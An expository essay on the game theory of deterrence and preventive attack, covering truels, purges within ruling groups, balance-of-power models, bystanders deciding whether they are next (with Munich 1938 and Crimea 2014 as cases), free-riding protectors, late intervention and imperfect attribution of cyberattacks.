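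Peace is easier to keep when the players don't know when the contest will end, because none of them can plan to take the last shot. *Truel in the Sun* reports that Kilgour and Brams count this among their more robust findings, along with the fragility of pacts. They hoped that understanding truels would make aggressive players more cautious. The findings imply that a rival is in more danger when an attacker thinks one strike could end the contest for good.

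Bossert and colleagues find that when three players choose simultaneously whether to fire, an agreement that all hold fire can be stable without uncertainty about when the game ends, provided the agreement is binding. But this assumes away the commitment problem, since someone has to enforce the agreement.

It is also unclear how far peace through mutual fear extends to larger groups. In 1973 the computer scientist Donald Knuth argued that it is best for everyone to pass if and only if there are exactly three players. After corresponding with Knuth, Chow called the argument unsatisfactory in *Archive discussion* (1996), a post to an online puzzle group.

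### Purges inside a ruling group

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, presents a model of purges that gives a clearer answer for larger groups. In the model, each member of a ruling group has a fixed amount of power, which all the others know. Members who together have more than half of the group's power can remove the rest permanently. The survivors share the benefits of ruling in proportion to their power, so each member wants to survive and wants the other survivors to be as weak as possible. Nobody can make a binding promise not to purge an ally later.

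Suppose three members, A, B and C, have powers 3, 4 and 5. The total is 12, so any two of them have more than half and can remove the third. But the stronger of the two would then have more than half of the remaining power and could remove the weaker. A would therefore refuse to join B or C, and B would refuse to join C, so all three stay.

Adding a fourth member, D, with power 10, changes this, and the other three remove him even though he is the strongest. The total is now 22, and A, B and C have 12 between them, just enough to remove D. They can do so safely because they then return to the stable group of three. D can't save himself by offering to join two of the others against the third. He would have more power than the two combined (the strongest pair has 9), so they would expect him to remove them next.

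A group is *self-enforcing* if it contains no smaller self-enforcing group with enough power to remove its other members. A single person is always self-enforcing, and the status of each larger group follows from the status of the smaller groups within it. In general, the least powerful self-enforcing group that can remove everyone else ends up ruling. If no smaller group qualifies, everyone stays. This rule does not cover exact ties in power.

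The same arithmetic can lead to a preventive strike. As long as D's power is between 5 and 12, the other three will remove him. If it exceeds 12, he has more power than all of them together and can remove them. If A, B and C expect D to grow from 10 to 13, they have to act before he passes 12. Fear of each other doesn't stop them, because removing D leaves three people who keep one another in check. That fear does stop A and B from removing C, since one of the two would be exposed afterwards.

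Adding armed observers does not necessarily make anyone safer. When all members have nearly equal power, the rule implies that groups of one, three, seven or fifteen are stable, while groups of sizes in between are not. In a group of four or five, three members can remove the others and then live safely together. In a group of seven, it takes four to remove anyone, and three of those four could then remove the fourth, so at least one of them has a reason to refuse.

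Raising the share of power needed to remove someone can make a purge more likely. Under the simple majority rule, A was safe only because B and C couldn't trust each other. If removal takes 60 per cent of the group's power instead, B and C can still remove A, since they have 75 per cent. But C would then have only 56 per cent of the power in the remaining pair, too little to remove B. B no longer has to fear C, so the two can safely remove A.

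A stable group can also break down easily when power shifts. Suppose C's power in the original group of three is about to grow from 5 to 8. He will soon be stronger than A and B combined, so holding back will no longer save A. If A helps B remove C, B will then remove A, and if A refuses, C will remove him. A will therefore join whichever of them offers him slightly better terms, such as exile instead of prison.

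A ruler can lower the risk by keeping any combination of colleagues from becoming strong enough to remove him. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) survey later research on coups and on the breakdown of a dictator's support. They argue that dictators often give loyalists jobs that require competence because they want to survive such threats. Keeping the people around him weak may protect a dictator from a purge but make him govern somewhat less well.

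### States that grow at different rates

Members of a ruling group can't hand over part of their power in the purge model, but states can sometimes give up territory or wealth. Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook's *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (1986) is built around such transfers. In their model, each state's resources serve as both wealth and military strength. States that together hold more than half of all resources can destroy the rest and divide what they take. A state with exactly half is safe because the others combined can only match it. Each state wants first to survive and then to have as many resources as possible.

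In an invented example, a dominant agent has 45 units, a rival has 35 and an observer has 20. The dominant agent and the observer together have 65 of the 100 units, so they could destroy the rival. Only those two would then remain, and either could destroy the other if it had more than 50. The observer will therefore join the attack only if it ends up with 50, leaving the dominant agent with the other 50.

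The rival can make a better offer by handing 5 units to the dominant agent, which then has 50 without fighting. Nobody then has a reason to attack. The rival and the observer have 50 between them, which isn't enough to defeat the dominant agent. Neither will help the dominant agent destroy the other unless it ends up with 50 itself, and then the dominant agent would gain nothing. All three states survive, but the rival has given up 5 units to be safe. Here, the threat that others will combine leads the rival to transfer resources to the strongest state, whereas in the purge model the same threat can lead to the strongest member's removal.

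In this theory, a state is safe only if others might need it. With resources of 30, 30, 30 and 10, any two of the larger states can defeat the rest, and the smallest can't turn a losing coalition into a winning one. Niou and Ordeshook call such a state *inessential*, and the others can absorb it without endangering themselves. The 1772 partition of Poland had some of these features. Russia, Prussia and Austria each took part of the country, in shares meant to preserve the balance among them. Bystanders who might have feared an expanding neighbour became its partners because each received a share.

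In *Preventive War and the Balance of Power* (1987), Niou and Ordeshook let states grow at different rates. The example with 45, 35 and 20 shows why the rate matters under the basic rules. If the rival is about to double from 35 to 70 while the others stand still, it will have more than half of the new total of 135 and will be able to destroy both of them. The observer might normally refuse to help the dominant agent for fear of being left alone with it, but now waiting would be fatal, and an equal division after a joint attack offers at least a chance of survival. The rival is therefore in serious danger of a preventive strike.

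The rival can still avoid one by giving up resources before it grows. If it hands 5 units to the dominant agent now, it will double from 30 to 60 instead of from 35 to 70. It will then be the largest state, but it will have less than half of the total of 130, so the other two will still be able to stop it together. This is similar to Chadefaux's solution for two states, in which the rising state limits its own future strength. With an observer present, the rival only has to stay weaker than the other two combined, even if it becomes stronger than the dominant agent.

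If the rival is growing too slowly to outweigh everyone else, the observer has a reason to protect it as a counterweight to the dominant agent. Suppose the rival will grow only from 35 to 50. The other two will have 65 of the new total of 115 and can still defeat it. Destroying it would leave the observer alone with the dominant agent. Even if they divided everything equally, the observer would be safe only while both grew at the same rate. If the dominant agent grew slightly faster, it would soon have more than half, and no third agent would be left to help the observer.

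The example also assumes that the victors divide the spoils as agreed. If the dominant agent kept most of the defeated rival's resources, it would destroy the observer next, so the observer has to trust its partner just when it is most exposed. In the purge model, no such trust is possible. Real cases probably fall somewhere in between. For instance, an observer whose own army seizes its share during the fighting depends less on its partner's word than one that must wait for a transfer afterwards.

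### Whether survivors can tell who is next

In all three models, everyone knows how strong the others are and can work out whom a strike would expose. The models differ a good deal in how much their results depend on this knowledge.

In the truel, Black shoots at Blue because he expects Blue to shoot him next, but he can be quite unsure of this and still do better by shooting. Holding fire is better only if he is more than 6/7 sure that Blue will shoot Red instead, because killing Blue removes the danger whichever target Blue had in mind.

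The stable group with powers 3, 4 and 5 is much more sensitive to doubt about relative power. A refuses to help B remove C because he knows that B is stronger. If neither A nor B knows which of them is stronger, each may hope to win the second purge and rule alone. A now gets a quarter of the benefits and B a third. If being purged is worth 0 and ruling alone is worth 1, A will take part when his chance of beating B is above 1/4, and B will when his chance of beating A is above 1/3. At even odds, both join the plot.

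The result changes if losing is worse than getting nothing. If being purged counts as minus 1, A needs a chance of winning above 5/8 and B needs a chance above 2/3. Their true chances add up to 1, so they can't both be that high, and the plot goes ahead only if at least one of them is overconfident. Fear of being next therefore deters an uncertain plotter much better when losing means death than when it means retirement. People who have survived earlier purges may be especially prone to overconfidence, which can override that fear.

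An attacker also benefits if each survivor thinks someone else would be next, and a bystander may find it hard to check whether that is true. This matters more to a weak member who has to choose an ally than to Black, who can remove the danger himself.

Power can also shift after the strike, in ways nobody foresaw. The Soviet leadership in 1953 looked in some respects like the group with powers 3, 4, 5 and 10. Lavrenti Beria controlled the security police, and his colleagues all had reason to fear him. They arrested him three months after Stalin's death, and he was dead by the end of the year. In the model, the survivors of such a purge are safe from each other because their relative power stays the same. But Nikita Khrushchev used his position in the party to gain strength. Georgy Malenkov lost the premiership in 1955, and in 1957 Khrushchev drove him out of the leadership along with Vyacheslav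 Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich. All three had supported Beria's removal, and any balance of power they had counted on to keep them safe afterwards lasted no more than four years.

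## A bystander who must guess whether it is next

In the truel and the purge model, survivors know how strong everyone is and can usually work out who would be next. A real bystander often can't, because it doesn't know what the attacker wants. An attack on a neighbour may be the start of a campaign, or it may come from a quarrel with that neighbour alone. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models this doubt. The title comes from Martin Niemöller's lines about people who kept silent while the Nazis came for other groups.

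In the model, everyone sees the attack and knows who made it, and the victims are strong enough to resist if they act together. The only uncertain condition for deterrence is the bystander's willingness to act, which depends on its guess about the attacker's aims.

### Two victims and one attacker

Conquering the first of two potential victims is worth b₁ to the attacker, and conquering the second is worth b₂. Both values lie between 0 and 1, and b₂ is never larger than b₁, perhaps because the first victim is closer or because the attacker has an old claim to its territory. Everyone knows this ranking, but only the attacker knows the actual values. Each attack also causes the attacker a loss of c, which everyone knows and which can include soldiers, money and damage to its reputation.

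The attacker moves first and either attacks the first victim or does nothing. The first victim then surrenders or fights. If it fights, the second victim, who is the bystander, decides whether to join in. If the bystander joins, the two victims fight the attacker together and the game ends. Otherwise the attacker deals with the first victim and can then attack the second, which has nobody left to help it.

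A victim loses ℓ if the attacker conquers it, and it pays d if it fights. The attacker wins with probability p₁ against one victim and with a lower probability p₂ against both. The model assumes

p₂ℓ + d < ℓ < p₁ℓ + d

so resisting together is better than surrendering, and surrendering is better than fighting alone. With ℓ = 1, d = 0.3, p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.2, a victim loses 0.5 on average in a joint fight, 1 by surrendering and 1.1 by fighting alone.

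If the victims knew b₁ and b₂, the attacker could not take them one after the other while each stayed passive. An attacker with b₂ above c will attack the second victim once the first has fallen. The bystander would then lose 1 by waiting but only 0.5 by joining now, so it joins, and the first victim fights, expecting this help. The attacker can still fight both at once, but that is worthwhile only if p₂(b₁ + b₂) is at least 2c. With these numbers, it is never worthwhile when c is above 0.2.

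The bystander sees the first victim fight before it decides, so the two can fail to unite only because the bystander doubts that it is a target. If both had to decide at the same moment, each might also surrender for fear that the other would. The attacker has nothing to gain from a different order. Both victims would know they were targets if it attacked them at once, and the more valuable one would know it was a target if the attacker started with the less valuable one.

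### When the bystander stays out

If the bystander is not going to help, the first victim surrenders. An attacker who expects this will attack whenever b₁ is at least c, and will go on to the second victim if b₂ is also at least c. The first attack therefore tells the bystander that b₁ is at least c, and it has to estimate how likely it is that b₂ is too:

φ(c) = Pr(b₂ ≥ c, given that b₁ ≥ c)

Staying out costs the bystander φ(c)ℓ on average, while joining costs p₂ℓ + d. It stays out if

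φ(c) ≤ (p₂ℓ + d) / ℓ

The right side is the bystander's threshold. With the numbers above, it is 0.5, so the bystander helps only if it thinks it is more likely than not to be next.

In the simplest case, all pairs of values with b₂ no larger than b₁ are equally likely. On a graph these pairs fill a triangle, and picking one is the same as drawing two independent numbers between 0 and 1 and calling the larger one b₁. The larger number is at least c unless both fall below c, so its probability of reaching c is 1 − c². Both numbers reach c with probability (1 − c)². This gives

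φ(c) = (1 − c)² / (1 − c²) = (1 − c) / (1 + c)

which equals 0.5 when c is 1/3. From that cost upwards, the attacker can divide the victims and take both in turn.

This calculation assumes that the attacker can reach the second victim even after losing to the first. If the attacker must beat the first victim before attacking the second, staying out is less dangerous, because the first victim might stop the attacker alone. The condition becomes p₁φ(c) ≤ 0.5, and division works when the cost is about 0.23 or higher.

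### When both victims expect to fight

The victims can also expect to unite, which Che and colleagues call the collective-resistance equilibrium. An attacker then strikes only if it would gain from fighting both at once. Such an attacker usually wants both victims, so a first attack is more alarming than it would be if everyone expected a surrender. The bystander joins if, given an attack by such an attacker, its probability of being next is at least the threshold.

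In the worked example, this equilibrium exists at every cost and is the only one when the cost is below 1/3. When the cost is 1/3 or higher, both equilibria exist, and the same attack can lead to surrender or joint resistance, depending on how the victims expect each other to interpret it.

Once c reaches 0.2, the prospect of a united defence deters every attacker, but this deterrence depends on how the bystander would interpret an attack that no one has reason to make. Che and colleagues assume it would conclude that the attacker wanted both victims. If it instead thought the attacker had expected a surrender, its estimate would return to φ(c), and it would stay out at costs above 1/3. Their assumption has some support, because the attackers that value both victims most are the last to give up as resistance becomes more likely.

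When the conditions for both equilibria hold by some margin, there is also a third equilibrium in which the victims sometimes resist. If d is 0.4 instead of 0.3 and attacking lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.3, the attacker strikes with probability 0.80, and the victims fight back together in about a fifth of those attacks. An attacker hoping for a surrender can therefore face a joint defence even if it judged the odds correctly.

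### Why costlier aggression can be easier to get away with

The next table shows the worked example at different costs. Where both equilibria exist, it uses division, which the attacker prefers.

| Cost of an attack | φ(c) | Bystander | Probability of an attack on the first victim | Probability that the second victim is attacked or joins the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.82 | Joins | 0.50 | 0.50 |
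| 0.15 | 0.74 | Joins | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.30 | 0.54 | Joins | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.48 | Stays out | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | Stays out | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | Stays out | 0.36 | 0.04 |

Raising the cost of an attack from 0.30 to 0.35 increases the probability of an attack from zero to 0.88. When the cost is low, most attackers that want the first victim will also find the second worth attacking, so the first attack is a clear warning. When the cost is high, an attacker needs an unusually strong reason to make even one attack, probably one specific to that victim. The bystander therefore concludes that the attack is an exception and stays out. Che and colleagues suggest that this can happen when people regard aggression as unthinkable.

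In the comparison G > C + p × L, a higher cost of attacking raises C but can reduce p to zero. Observers who add a modest penalty to every attack might therefore weaken deterrence if the penalty raises the cost past the point where bystanders stop helping. Beyond that point, raising the cost further reduces attacks again, but much more slowly.

The result depends on which attackers a higher cost deters. Suppose half of possible attackers value the first victim at 0.4 and the second at nothing, while the other half value each victim at 0.9. If an attack costs 0.3 and the first victim is expected to surrender, both kinds attack, and the bystander's chance of being next is 0.5. If an attack costs 0.5, only those who value both victims attack, and the chance rises to 1. Che and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a rise in cost leaves the first victim with at least as large a share of its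 potential attackers as it leaves the second.

They also assume that every attacker minds condemnation equally. If some mind it less, an attacker that breaks a strong taboo may be one that doesn't care about taboos. It would then have less reason to spare the next victim, so the bystander should be more alarmed.

### Special victims and propaganda

A bystander also has to judge how similar its position is to the first victim's. At a cost of 1/3, it estimates the chance that it is next as 0.5 if the attacker's two values are independent, but 1 if they are always equal. Che and colleagues give the example of Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian communist leader, who described removing the opposition slice by slice as "salami tactics". Each opposition group could hope that he was targeting only the others.

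An attacker can more easily keep the bystander from helping the first victim if it has a publicly known reason for wanting that victim. At a cost of 0.3, the bystander puts the chance that it is next at 0.54, and it helps. If everyone knows that the first victim is worth an extra 0.2 to the attacker, more attackers with limited aims will strike, so the bystander's estimate falls to just under 0.5 and it stays out.

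A preventive attacker strikes because its victim is becoming stronger, so a bystander that isn't growing stronger can plausibly believe it is safe. Other rising rivals have much less reason to believe this, since the same motive applies to them.

Attackers can also use propaganda to make a strike look like an exception. In the model, a public message truthfully reveals whether b₁ exceeds b₂ by more than a certain amount. Suppose that amount and the cost of an attack are both 0.25. Without the message, the bystander estimates the chance that it is next at 0.6, and its readiness to help deters every attacker. If the message reveals a gap above 0.25, the estimate falls to 0.44 and the bystander stays out. Attackers with such a gap now strike, which raises the overall probability of an attack from zero to 0.56. These attackers do have a special interest in the first victim, but 44 per cent of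 them go on to attack the bystander too.

Revealing a small gap has the opposite effect. At a cost of 0.4, the bystander would normally stay out, but a message that the gap is at most 0.25 raises its estimate from 0.43 to 0.79. Allowing such messages lowers the overall probability of an attack from 0.84 to 0.54. Early victims therefore try to present the attack on them as part of a larger plan. Che and colleagues cite Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy, who told European audiences that Russian weapons aimed at Ukraine were already pointing at its neighbours.

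Real propaganda doesn't have to be truthful, and a bystander that expects every attacker to claim a special grievance should give the claim little weight. The claim may still persuade a bystander that wants to believe it. If that bystander convinces itself that the danger is half its true size, and gives this belief as much weight as the true one, its threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Division then works once the cost reaches 0.2, instead of 1/3.

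### Treaties

A neutrality treaty between the attacker and the bystander can make both victims less safe. The treaty penalizes the attacker for attacking the bystander, and penalizes the bystander equally for helping the first victim. At an attack cost of 0.25, a penalty of 0.05 is enough to keep the bystander out, because it lowers the bystander's estimate from 0.6 to 0.52 and raises the cost of joining from 0.5 to 0.55.

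Nobody would attack without the treaty, but with it the attacker strikes the first victim with probability 0.94 and the bystander with probability 0.49. The treaty increases what the attacker would lose by attacking the bystander, but it also removes the joint defence that kept the bystander safe.

Che and colleagues compare this with the 1939 pact between Germany and the Soviet Union, which made it easier to see a German attack on Poland as a limited war. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and Stalin dismissed warnings until the morning of the attack. The comparison is loose because the Soviet Union also took Polish territory, so it had more than reassurance to gain from the pact.

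A collective-defence treaty between the victims penalises whichever of them refuses to help the other. This gives the bystander a reason to help even if it thinks it is probably not next. The penalty must exceed 0.07 at an attack cost of 0.4, and 0.39 at a cost of 0.8, because the first attack looks much more like an exception at the higher cost. In the example, a large enough penalty stops all attacks at these costs, provided the victims can count on someone to impose it.

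### A third victim

Having allies of its own can make a bystander less willing to help the first victim. Che and colleagues show this with an example that keeps the same values of ℓ, d and p₂ but adds a third victim. Every attacker wants the first victim, 60 per cent also want the second, and some of those want the third as well. A victim loses 0.5 on average if two victims fight together and 0.4 if all three do.

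If only a fifth of the attackers that want the second victim also want the third, the third won't help the second later, because it would lose 0.2 on average by doing nothing and 0.5 by fighting. The second victim expects to lose 0.6 by waiting, so it helps the first victim now.

If four-fifths of attackers want the third victim, the third victim will help the second when the second is attacked. By waiting now, the second victim loses only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is less than it would lose even if all three resisted together now. So the second victim waits, and the first surrenders. The first victim loses its ally because the attacker is more likely to want everything.

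Che and colleagues apply this to NATO members near Ukraine, which could expect the whole alliance to defend them if Russia attacked them later. Russia may therefore have expected these countries to be less willing to fight for Ukraine. Che and colleagues do not claim that NATO's enlargement caused the invasion or that NATO members were indifferent to Ukraine.

### Munich in 1938

Their main historical example is the Munich Agreement, in which Britain, France and Italy accepted Hitler's demand for the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. He presented the demand as limited to a grievance about ethnic Germans.

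British records show that the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, accepted this interpretation. According to the secret *Note of Meeting of U.K. and Dominions Representatives* (1938), a colleague reported on 24 September that Chamberlain "was convinced that Herr Hitler's objectives were limited". Four days later, according to Hansard (1938), he repeated to Parliament Hitler's assurance that this was "the last of his territorial ambitions in Europe". The secret note is probably better evidence of what he believed, since he had less need to persuade anyone in private.

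Chamberlain's interpretation changed when Germany occupied the Czech provinces of Bohemia and Moravia in March 1939. On the day of the invasion, he pointed out that Germany was for the first time occupying people with whom it had "no racial connection" (Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2020). Two days later, as the historian Self quotes him, he asked whether this was "the last attack upon a small State" or whether others would follow. On 31 March he promised to support Poland, although he had no confirmation of rumours that Germany was about to attack it (*The British War Blue Book*, 1939). This is close to the inference in the model, because the second move ruled out the explanation that had made the first look limited.

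But Britain also had military, domestic and imperial reasons to stay out, as Che and colleagues acknowledge. They also mention the view of the political scientists Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy that Britain was largely buying time to rearm. In March 1939 Chamberlain said that nothing Britain, France or Russia could have done would have saved Czechoslovakia. If he had believed this the previous September, the model's assumption that joint resistance beats surrender would not hold, and certainty about Hitler's aims might not have changed his decision. But he was defending his record by March, so the remark is weak evidence of his earlier thinking.

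In the Munich crisis, Britain and France also used an option that the model leaves out. They pressed the victim to concede before an attack could bring a defence treaty into force. In the model, a bystander bound by such a treaty can only fight or incur the penalty for refusing. France had a treaty obligation to defend Czechoslovakia, and Britain told France in late September that it would support it in a resulting war. According to Hansard, the two governments had already looked for a solution that would not "automatically compel France to take action", and had urged the Czechoslovak government to give up the territory.

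### Crimea in 2014

Russia justified its annexation of Crimea from Ukraine by appealing to local separatism and the peninsula's special history. Eight years later it launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Che and colleagues place Crimea alongside Germany's remilitarisation of the Rhineland in 1936 as costly acts that the aggressor presented as exceptions. Crimea fits their result about cost, but testing that result would require evidence that other governments were less alarmed because the act had been so costly. Che and colleagues offer no evidence of what those governments believed in 2014.

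In the model, the attacker's aims are also set before the first attack. If Russia's aims grew after 2014, perhaps because the response was mild, governments that saw a limited operation at the time may have been right. The second victim is also hard to identify, since the 2022 invasion struck the same country that had lost Crimea. Che and colleagues read the response to that invasion as an example of the joint resistance that an attacker hoping for acquiescence may meet. But Western governments sent weapons and money without sending their armies to fight, which falls between joining and staying out.

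In the Munich and Crimea cases, a second attack followed the first, which makes the bystanders look naive in hindsight. In the worked example with an attack cost of 0.4, however, 57 per cent of attackers stop after the first victim, so a bystander that stays out because it expects to be spared is right more often than not. To judge how well real bystanders interpret first attacks, researchers would also have to count the attackers that stopped.

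## Outside protectors and four ways their threats fail

A bystander that may be attacked next has its own safety at stake in deciding whether to resist an attacker. Many observers lack this motive, but a distant power, an alliance or an international body may still want to punish a strike because it values the victim, wants to keep order or has promised to help. Such an outside protector can fail to deter an attacker even when it is far stronger. Protectors may leave the job to each other, arrive too late or not know whom to punish. A promise of protection may also make the protected state so confident that it refuses a settlement it would otherwise have accepted.

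### Leaving it to someone else

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled the first problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). In his model, any one member of a group can provide something they all want, but only by giving something up. Suppose N observers each gain v if somebody punishes an attacker. One punisher is enough, and anyone who punishes loses c, which is less than v. The observers decide simultaneously, without talking to each other.

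A single observer would act, since v is larger than c. With two or more, the best choice depends on the others. An observer should do nothing if someone else is going to act, and should act if nobody else will. If all the observers reason alike, each stays out with the same probability q. Acting yields v − c for certain. Staying out yields v unless the other N − 1 observers all stay out too, which happens with probability qᴺ⁻¹. The two choices are equally good when qᴺ⁻¹ = c/v, so the probability that nobody acts is

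qᴺ = (c/v)^(N/(N−1))

| Cost of punishing as a share of its value (c/v) | One observer | Two | Ten | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

More observers therefore make punishment less likely, but the probability of inaction never exceeds c/v. Free-riding does little harm if an observer would lose little by punishing compared with what it has at stake. If it would lose nearly as much as it has at stake, free-riding does a lot of harm, and most of that harm comes from adding the second observer. Outside protectors are more likely than threatened bystanders to face this second case, because they have less to lose if the attacker succeeds.

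The observers also gain nothing from being many, because in this equilibrium each can expect only v − c, the same as if it acted every time. Having them take turns to act doesn't remove the problem either. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom 2012) finds that inaction still grows with the size of the group when only one of several volunteers has to act.

Diekmann concludes that the game has a definite solution only if the players can communicate freely. Observers who can talk can choose one of themselves as the punisher. That observer acts because it knows nobody else will, and the rest have no reason to join in. A treaty that names a guarantor could therefore work without penalties, provided that the guarantor alone gains more from punishing than it loses. A treaty that makes ten states jointly responsible, without saying who goes first, leaves them in roughly the same position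 as having no treaty. *Let George Do It*, a paper on the same game, points out that some large groups do overcome free-riding, so the equilibrium without communication probably understates how likely groups are to act when they have had time to organise.

Raising the stakes also helps. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* (2009) points out the odd implication that people are more likely to provide a common good when its absence does more damage. With ten observers and c/v at 0.2, doubling v cuts the probability of inaction from 0.17 to 0.08. Observers could deliberately raise v by staking their reputations on a response, though they would then lose more if nobody acts.

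States that are in danger can free-ride too. In *The collective security dilemma of preemptive strikes*, Konrad (2024) studies potential victims who can neutralise raiders before the raiders attack. The number of raids depends on the order in which the victims act, and is lowest if the least attractive target acts first and the most attractive acts last.

For example, suppose two raiders threaten a rich state and a poor one. Each state can neutralise one raider, and would lose less by doing so than by being raided. Any raider left over attacks the richest target still available. If the rich state has to act first, it does nothing, because if it removed one raider, the other would attack it and the poor state would have no reason to intervene. The poor state then removes one raider to protect itself, and the other raids the rich state. If the poor state acts first, it removes one raider because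 it knows the rich state will otherwise do nothing. The rich state then removes the other, and no raid takes place. This order works because the state that acts last has the strongest reason to remove the remaining raider. However, threatened states can seldom choose their order, and a rich state that sees raiders coming may not be able to wait.

Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, shows that observers who can watch each other must decide how long to wait before volunteering, in the hope that somebody else will move first. Even if one of them eventually acts, the attacker has faced no outside interference during the wait.

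### Help that comes late

It might seem that late help is always better than none. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, argue that this depends on why the two sides might fight. In their model, two armed groups decide again and again whether to stay peaceful or attack. Once either attacks, war begins, and each group's total payoff depends on who moved first:

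- P is the value of lasting peace;
- F is the payoff from a surprise attack on a peaceful opponent;
- W is the payoff when both attack at once;
- S is the payoff of the group that suffers a surprise attack.

The *predatory motive* for war, F − P, is what a group gains by attacking an opponent that would have stayed peaceful. The *preemptive motive*, W − S, is what it saves by attacking when the other side is attacking anyway.

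If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, they can rely on each other, and only the predatory motive matters. Peace can last if P is at least F.

A little doubt changes this a great deal. Suppose each group makes its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the value of peace and attacks if the estimate falls below some cut-off. A group whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off thinks the other group's estimate is as likely to be below it as above. It therefore has to choose as if the other were equally likely to attack or to stay peaceful, however accurate the estimates are. At even odds, peace yields (P + S)/2 and attacking yields (F + W)/2, so peace survives only if

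P > F + W − S

Game theorists say that peace is then *risk-dominant*. For two groups of unequal strength, the condition is that P exceeds each group's F and that

(P − F₁)(P − F₂) > (W₁ − S₁)(W₂ − S₂)

An outside protector that promises to stop a war after it has begun strengthens the predatory motive, because it spares the attacker the long war that would have followed its first gains. It also weakens the preemptive motive, because it limits what the victim of a surprise attack can lose.

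Suppose both groups value next year's payoff at nine-tenths of this year's. The first year then counts for a tenth of the total, and all later years together count for nine-tenths. A surprise attacker gets 9 in the first year and 2 a year after that, while its victim gets nothing in the first year. If both attack at once, each gets 1 a year. After one year of fighting, outsiders can impose a settlement worth 4 a year to each side. The table shows how much peace must be worth per year to last.

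| | No intervention | Settlement after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group fears a surprise attack | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Both fear one, and the victim would go on to lose 8 a year | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| Both fear one, but the victim would recover to 1 a year | 2.8 | 4.6 |

If neither group is afraid, the promise of a settlement makes peace harder to keep, because an attacker can take its 9 and count on outsiders to spare it the consequences. The same is true if the victim could recover and fight back, because being caught by surprise then does it little harm. But if the victim's position would keep getting worse, most of the danger comes from mutual fear, and the promise removes most of that fear. If peace is worth 6 a year in this case, it fails without the promise. With the promise, it lasts even if the outsiders take three years to arrive, but not if they take four.

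Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that outsiders should promise to intervene where an early advantage would last and grow. Where victims can retaliate effectively, promising help that would come late may be worse than promising none.

The harm comes from treating both sides alike. Suppose the outsiders instead imposed a settlement that left a lone attacker with 1 a year and gave its victim 7. Attacking a peaceful opponent would then be worth only 1.8 a year on average, and a group would rather suffer a surprise attack than join in a simultaneous one. Peace would last whenever it was worth more than 1.8 a year. This seems the best reply to the problem of delay, but it works only if the outsiders can tell who attacked first and the victim survives long enough to receive the settlement. If a dominant agent can destroy its rival completely in the first week, a promised settlement cannot reassure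 the rival, and only the threat of punishment is left.

Outsiders who can't arrive in time might arm the weaker side instead, but Chassang and Padro i Miquel warn against arming it so heavily that it equals the stronger side. If P is 10 and each group has an F of 7 and a preemptive motive of 4, peace fails, because 3 × 3 is less than 4 × 4. Suppose instead that one group is much stronger, with an F of 9 and a preemptive motive of 0.5, while the weaker one has an F of 4 and a preemptive motive of 1. Peace then lasts, because 1 × 6 is more than 0.5 × 1. A surprise attack by the weak group would gain it little and do the strong group little harm. The weak group still needs enough weapons to keep the strong one's F below 10.

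Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that very destructive weapons such as nuclear bombs tend to deter both sides, whereas guns can make war more likely if they do much more damage to the side caught unprepared.

In their model, neither group expects the other to grow, so neither has a motive for a preventive strike. Outsiders' promise to stop a surprise attack next year will not make a dominant agent feel safer if it fears a bad bargain in ten years.

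### Attackers who hide behind each other

Poor attribution lowers the expected punishment. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that it also makes each potential attacker's behaviour affect how safe the others feel.

In their model, at most one of several potential attackers gets an opportunity to strike a defender. The defender then sees some evidence and decides whom to punish, if anyone. It can make three kinds of mistake:

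- a *false alarm*, in which it perceives an attack that never happened;
- a *detection failure*, in which it misses a real one;
- a *misidentification*, in which it blames the wrong attacker.

The researchers mainly have cyberattacks in mind, and all three mistakes have occurred there. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported what looked like a Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but hackers working for the party's Michigan branch had staged it as a test. Iran spent more than a year blaming faulty parts, incompetence and sabotage for centrifuge breakdowns caused by the Stuxnet computer worm. In 1998 three teenagers in California and Israel carried out a series of intrusions that the United States attributed to Iraq. It sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, which the traffic had passed through.

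Baliga and colleagues work through an example with invented numbers, in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Each has the opportunity to attack a third of the time, and in the remaining third neither does. Given the opportunity, Israel attacks with probability 0.8 and Saudi Arabia with probability 0.5. Two-thirds of Israeli attacks leave evidence that points to Israel, but so do a third of Saudi attacks. Another third of Saudi attacks leave evidence that could only be Saudi. Iran fails to detect the remaining third of each country's attacks. It retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked.

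When the evidence points to Israel, Iran can be 76 per cent sure that Israel attacked, so it retaliates. Israel therefore holds back in the fifth of cases where its gain from attacking would be only half the harm it would suffer from retaliation. Suppose Saudi Arabia becomes more aggressive and attacks with probability 0.6. If Israel behaved as before, the same evidence would leave Iran only 73 per cent sure, and Iran would not retaliate. Israel can therefore attack more often, even though its own aims and weapons have not changed. In the new equilibrium, Israel attacks with probability 0.9, and Iran retaliates only three times in four when the evidence points to Israel.

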